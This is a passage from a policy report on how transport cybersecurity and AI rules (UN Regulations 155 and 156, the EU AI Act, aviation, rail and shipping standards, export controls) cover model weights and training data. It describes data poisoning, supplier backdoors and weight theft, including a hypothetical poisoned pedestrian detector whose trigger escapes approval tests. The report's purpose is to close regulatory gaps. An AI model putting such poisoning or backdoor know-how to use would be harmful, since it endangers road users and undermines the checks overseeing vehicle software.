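Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that they manage cybersecurity from a vehicle type's development until no vehicles of that type remain in use. For each new type, the manufacturer must also assess the risks, including those from suppliers, apply "proportionate mitigations" and test them. A national approval authority, or a testing body acting for it, reviews the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle. The manufacturer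 must then report on attacks at least once a year, and the authority can withdraw the certificate if the response is inadequate. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, the requirements took effect in the EU in July 2022 for new vehicle types and July 2024 for existing ones.

Annex 5, the part of the regulation that matters most for AI, lists threats and their mitigations. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered every listed threat. AI, models and training data do not appear in the list, so each attack on a model has to fit under a more general entry.

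| Attack | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Mitigation it calls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee copies weights or recordings | "Abuse of privileges by staff" | Controls on back-end servers against insiders | Training systems with no link to vehicles in service |
| An owner copies the model from a car | "Extraction of copyright or proprietary software" | Access control for data and code | Copies made from the chip's emissions or the model's answers |
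| A thief takes the signing key | "Compromise of cryptographic keys of the software provider" | Secure key storage | How many people must approve a release |
| A supplier delivers a model with a backdoor | "Hardware or software, engineered to enable an attack" | "Cybersecurity best practices" in development | How to test for a backdoor |
| A buyer finds the last owner's recordings | Personal data leaking when a car changes user | Good practice in storing personal data | Weights left on scrapped computers |
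| An outsider poisons the training data | None | None | Everything |

Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so a manufacturer that knows about data poisoning can't ignore it. But an authority has a much clearer case for refusing approval when the threat is on the list.

The regulation is also weak on theft from the developer. Its entries on back-end servers cover those "related to vehicles in the field", which would include a server that sends out updates but perhaps not one that holds an unreleased teacher model. It defines risk in terms of a vehicle's vulnerabilities, and the thefts from Waymo, Apple and Valeo did not exploit any. The EU's NIS2 Directive fills part of this gap by requiring larger carmakers and transport operators to manage risks to their own networks, under national laws that each member state enforces. Trade-secret law also gives companies a reason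 to act, since they can lose the right to sue over a secret they took no reasonable steps to protect.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), on software updates, comes closer to describing an AI model. The Spanish version, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of digital data and instructions. A model's weights are digital data, so new weights appear to count as new software even if no code changes.

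Under UNECE's rules, manufacturers must take reasonable steps to protect updates from tampering before and during delivery. If a vehicle type uses the software identification numbers defined in the rules, they must keep an auditable register of the software each number covers, with hashes or similar codes for each version. They must also record which vehicles each update is meant for. An investigator could use these records to identify which model a car was supposed to be running, but the records need not show the data used to train it.

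Deciding when a retrained model needs new approval is harder. The manufacturer must judge, among other things, whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". Engineers can often show that a change to ordinary parking code does not affect the brakes, but retraining a model gives no such assurance, and the regulation provides no method for judging how far the old tests still apply.

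In the EU, this regulation has covered all new vehicle types since July 2024. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, it has also covered new complete vehicles since July 2026 if their makers update type-approved functions after registration. Vehicles that several companies build in stages have until July 2029 to comply.

Both regulations were still changing in 2026. In March, Germany proposed that a single authority should both certify a manufacturer's security management and approve its vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Germany said that a case in which two countries' authorities had split these tasks had caused problems with assessment and enforcement. Britain replied that the rule would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. In May, the two countries joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a new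 proposal on the subject. The split matters for AI because the security certificate covers the company's processes, which would include any controls on retraining, while the approval covers the vehicle that receives the retrained model.

Security rules also don't entitle a carmaker to shut out independent workshops. Regulation 155 does not override laws on authorised access to vehicles, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026), now in force, sets requirements and procedures for secure access to on-board diagnostic information. A carmaker that locks its driving model to one chip still has to comply with such rules.

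Voluntary standards supply much of the detail. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes how to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. The Vehicle Certification Agency notes that the standard corresponds closely to Regulation 155, and recommends its clause on dividing security work between manufacturers and suppliers. The clause is useful because suppliers can't obtain approval under Regulation 155 themselves, so manufacturers have to pass their duties on to them by contract. ISO/SAE 21434 has no requirements specific to AI. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in vehicles, including the quality of training data, but its subject is safety, so it is more useful for finding accidental labelling errors than for preventing deliberate ones.

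China instead has mandatory national standards, including GB 44495 for vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496 for software updates. Both have applied to newly approved vehicle types since January 2026, and existing types have until January 2028 to comply. GB 44495 relies more on set technical tests than UN Regulation 155 does, and it bars vehicles from sending data directly abroad. Like the UN rules, these standards cover AI models as software and data.

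### Aviation

The EU's aviation rules on information security, known as Part-IS, bind organisations and authorities, while separate certification rules cover the cybersecurity of aircraft. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the first Part-IS regulation has applied since 16 October 2025, mainly to companies that design and build aircraft and to airports. The second has applied since 22 February 2026 to airlines, maintenance firms, air traffic services and others.

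Each organisation must run a management system for information security risks that could affect aviation safety, control the work it contracts out, and report serious incidents. EASA or the national aviation authority checks compliance. An airline that uses a model to schedule engine inspections would have to consider what could happen if someone altered the model's weights, because a missed inspection could endanger an aircraft. These rules provide less reason to protect the weights from copying, because a stolen copy endangers nobody unless an attacker can use it to plan a more harmful attack.

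Part-IS contains no separate duties for AI models or training data. EASA's plan for its AI rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists Part-IS among the regulations the agency intends to amend. As a first step, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which is meant to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. The notice is a consultation draft and is not binding. The plan leaves changes for particular fields, such as air operations and aerodromes, to later stages. Until those stages are complete, an applicant with an AI system has to rely on general certification rules and whatever it can agree with the agency.

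### Rail and shipping

European rail companies commonly use CLC/TS 50701, a technical specification that adapts industrial cybersecurity standards to trains, signalling and stations. IEC 63452 is its intended international successor. Both are voluntary unless a contract or national rule requires them, and neither sets requirements for training data or model weights. A track-inspection model would be treated like any other software in the part of the railway where it runs.

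Binding duties come from more general laws. NIS2 covers rail operators and infrastructure managers in the EU. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products that contain software, will set security requirements for many rail components. It does not exempt trains, but it does exempt type-approved road vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment, which have their own rules.

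In Britain, the Office of Rail and Road has decided not to write rules for AI. "Our role is not to regulate AI itself", it says in its 2026 plan. Instead, it applies existing safety law to whatever technology an operator chooses. It promised a digital safety strategy by September 2026 and updated guidance on AI by the end of the year. The plan contains no security standard for models.

The strictest rules for ships come from classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships and whose approval owners need for insurance and registration. Their joint requirements E26 and E27 apply to ships contracted for construction since July 2024. E26 covers the whole ship, and E27 covers equipment installed by suppliers. They require measures such as access control, malware protection and a way to recover after an attack. They have no separate rules for AI, so the same requirements apply to a collision-avoidance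 model as to an engine controller. Older ships are subject to a broader International Maritime Organization requirement to include cyber risks in their safety management.

### How the EU AI Act treats transport

The AI Act applies most of its security duties to high-risk systems. Whether those duties apply directly to a transport system depends on how it qualifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed several dates.

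| System | Treatment under the Act | Security duties |
|---|---|---|
| Software that sets motorway signals to prevent crashes | High-risk, as a safety component in road traffic | Directly, from 2 December 2027 |
| Model that drives a car, train or aircraft | Left to sector law | Only through future sector rules |
| Safety system in a cable car or pleasure boat | High-risk if the product needs an outside assessment | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
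| Automated port crane | Machinery, which the 2026 amendments moved to sector law | Through machinery rules, by 2 August 2028 |
| Forecast of late buses | Probably not high-risk | None |

Annex I, Section B of the Act covers cars, trains, ships' equipment and aircraft. For these, the amended text provides that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". Article 6(1) defines which systems are high-risk, and Article 60a lets member states permit trials in real conditions. Among the later articles, those on sector law tell the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new sector rules. They have applied since 27 July 2026, but they bind the Commission and not carmakers. They also set no deadline for new vehicle rules, so driverless taxis, unlike cable cars, have no date for AI security duties.

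How the EU AI Act applies to a road traffic system depends largely on whether the system is a "safety component", a term the European Union narrowed in 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the amendments, systems meant only to improve efficiency or convenience have no safety function. A model that retimes traffic lights to shorten queues might therefore fall outside the definition, unless a failure could send cars into each other's path. The Act lists road traffic but not air or rail traffic, which sector-specific law covers.

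The amendments delay the date for high-risk road traffic systems by 16 months from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review describes this as the most significant change in the amendments, though not a general pause. A private operator can keep a system already in use indefinitely without new duties unless its design changes significantly, while systems already in use that are meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The 2030 deadline applies to many existing traffic systems because they belong to cities or road agencies. The amendments don't specify whether retraining on new data is a significant design change. If it is not, a city could retrain its model, changing every weight, and still rely on the exemption.

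The central security duty is Article 15. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard from Europe's standards bodies, describes the aim as a system that can withstand "unauthorized third parties" who try to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, developers must be able to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

- poisoned training data
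- tampering with pre-trained components
- inputs designed to mislead the model
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

This list covers attacks on weights and training data much better than Annex 5 does. It covers insider attacks less well, because an engineer with permission to open the files isn't clearly an unauthorised third party. Developers assess their own road traffic systems, and national market authorities can investigate those systems afterwards.

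The draft standard is meant to show developers how to meet Article 15. It sets separate requirements for each of the five problems and has chapters on testing resistance to poisoning, testing confidentiality and using teams of mock attackers. CEN-CENELEC released it for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it in January 2027. It would still be voluntary, but if the EU cites it in its Official Journal, regulators would presume that a developer who follows it complies with the parts of the law it covers. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a developer who met it in full could still leave a storage bucket open, as Cariad did.

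A high-risk system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's formal declaration covers that part. The developer therefore does not have to prove the same thing twice.

### Where models and data may come from and go

Some governments also restrict who may supply a vehicle's software, however secure it is. The US Department of Commerce adopted its connected-vehicle rule in January 2025. From model year 2027, the rule bans the import and sale of passenger vehicles whose communication or automated-driving software comes from companies with ties to China or Russia. The ban extends to communication hardware in model year 2030. Importers and manufacturers must declare that they comply.

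The rule covers automated driving systems only if they can handle the whole driving task, which excludes ordinary driver assistance. It defines the banned software in general terms and doesn't specifically list model weights, but a model that steers the car is hard to separate from the software that runs it. Software designed before 17 March 2026 is exempt unless a company with such ties alters it later, and retraining would probably count as altering it. The ban depends on who made the software, whether or not the model has been poisoned, so the rule doesn't prohibit a poisoned model from an approved supplier.

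China's rules on automotive data, which took effect in 2021, require companies to store "important data" in China and to pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Important data includes video of the car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates, and most of the data used to train driving models fits this description. Foreign carmakers therefore often have to label Chinese recordings and train models on them inside China.

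In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, two Chinese bodies proposed a UN regulation on vehicle data security that would draw on China's national standards GB 44497 and GB 44464. They suggested having a basic framework ready by February 2028.

AI models can also be subject to export controls. Since 2020, China has required a licence to export some AI technologies, which it lists as restricted in its catalogue of controlled technologies. In October 2026 the government proposed further controls on AI exports. A driving model has to be installed in the car, so a supplier selling it abroad would have to export the weights, and would need a licence to do so if the model counted as a restricted technology.

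### A model retrained abroad

A hypothetical example shows how these rules combine. A French carmaker buys the pedestrian-detection model for its emergency brakes from a supplier in Shanghai and sends the supplier clips recorded in Europe. The supplier adds recordings from Chinese roads, retrains the model and returns the weights. The carmaker then signs the weights and sends them to cars already in use.

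When a carmaker sends video clips from Europe to China, EU privacy law applies first if the clips show people. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as equivalent to its own, so the carmaker needs a contract with approved safeguards and has to check that Chinese law would not make them ineffective. Blurring faces before the clips leave Europe would help protect the people shown.

If the Chinese recordings count as important data, they can't leave China without an assessment. It is less clear whether this also applies to weights trained on them. Membership inference can sometimes show that a particular clip was in the training set, but a few gigabytes of weights can't contain all the video. If the detector counted as a restricted technology, the supplier would also need an export licence for the model.

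Regulation 155 makes the carmaker responsible for risks from its supplier, and the approval authority checks the carmaker's evidence that it manages them. No European authority has to inspect the retraining itself. The evidence might be a contract, a questionnaire and ordinary test results, all of which could look good even if a labelling contractor in Shanghai had poisoned 0.5% of the images.

When the carmaker gets the model weights back, it has to record their version and hash, protect the update, and decide whether the change affects the approval of the brakes. If it does, the approval authority will want evidence that the car still stops for pedestrians, but the tests for this are unlikely to include the trigger for a backdoor. A file with a backdoor would also have a valid signature, because the carmaker approved it.

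The carmaker now has a privacy assessment, a supplier risk assessment, an update record and possibly Chinese export papers for one file. Several of these documents must include the same facts about who handled what, but none of the underlying rules specifically requires anyone to check the training data for tampering.

If the supplier had instead retrained a high-risk road traffic model, Article 15 of the AI Act would require measures against poisoning, where appropriate, from December 2027. The Act would also require a written agreement for the supplier to give the developer the information and technical access it needs, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaking that duty. In the United States, the braking model could probably still be sold because it doesn't drive the car by itself, but a robotaxi model from the same supplier would be illegal regardless of its training records.

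### AI-specific duties or general cybersecurity law

One argument for relying on general law is that rules on access control already cover the kinds of failure seen so far, such as those at Nexar and Valeo, and a special law on AI would have added little. General duties also stay relevant as new attacks appear. UNECE wrote Regulation 155 before researchers published several of the attacks on models, but its entry on extracting proprietary software still applies to many of them.

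Extra rules also have drawbacks. The European Union's stated reasons for amending the AI Act included the late arrival of standards and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". According to the Office of Rail and Road, a review of British rail safety law found low awareness of existing guidance. This suggests that some operators need help with current rules before they get new ones.

Supporters of AI-specific duties reply that poisoning has no close equivalent in ordinary software. Auditors can read code line by line but learn almost nothing from reading a model's weights. The European Union makes a similar argument in its 2026 amendments, which say the Act's requirements address "specific risks inherent to AI systems" and complement product law without duplicating it. Auditors working from a list also tend to look for what is on it, and Annex 5 has no entry for training data.

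The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can check compliance. The AI reviewer that Liao and colleagues tested missed nearly all their poisoned images, so developers couldn't yet comply with a law that required proof of clean data. CEN-CENELEC accepts that security techniques are more mature for some AI systems than for others, and lets developers use alternatives if they justify them in writing. An authority without its own AI specialists could find it hard to reject a well-written justification.

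Auditors can already check whether a developer has records of which supplier labelled each image, which data went into each model, and who can export the weights. UNECE could require these records by adding training data and model theft to Annex 5, without creating a new approval system. It has an opportunity to do so because its cybersecurity group was reviewing the security requirements in planned rules for automated driving in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would not catch every backdoor, but it would give authorities a clear reason to refuse approval to a carmaker that can't explain where its model came from.
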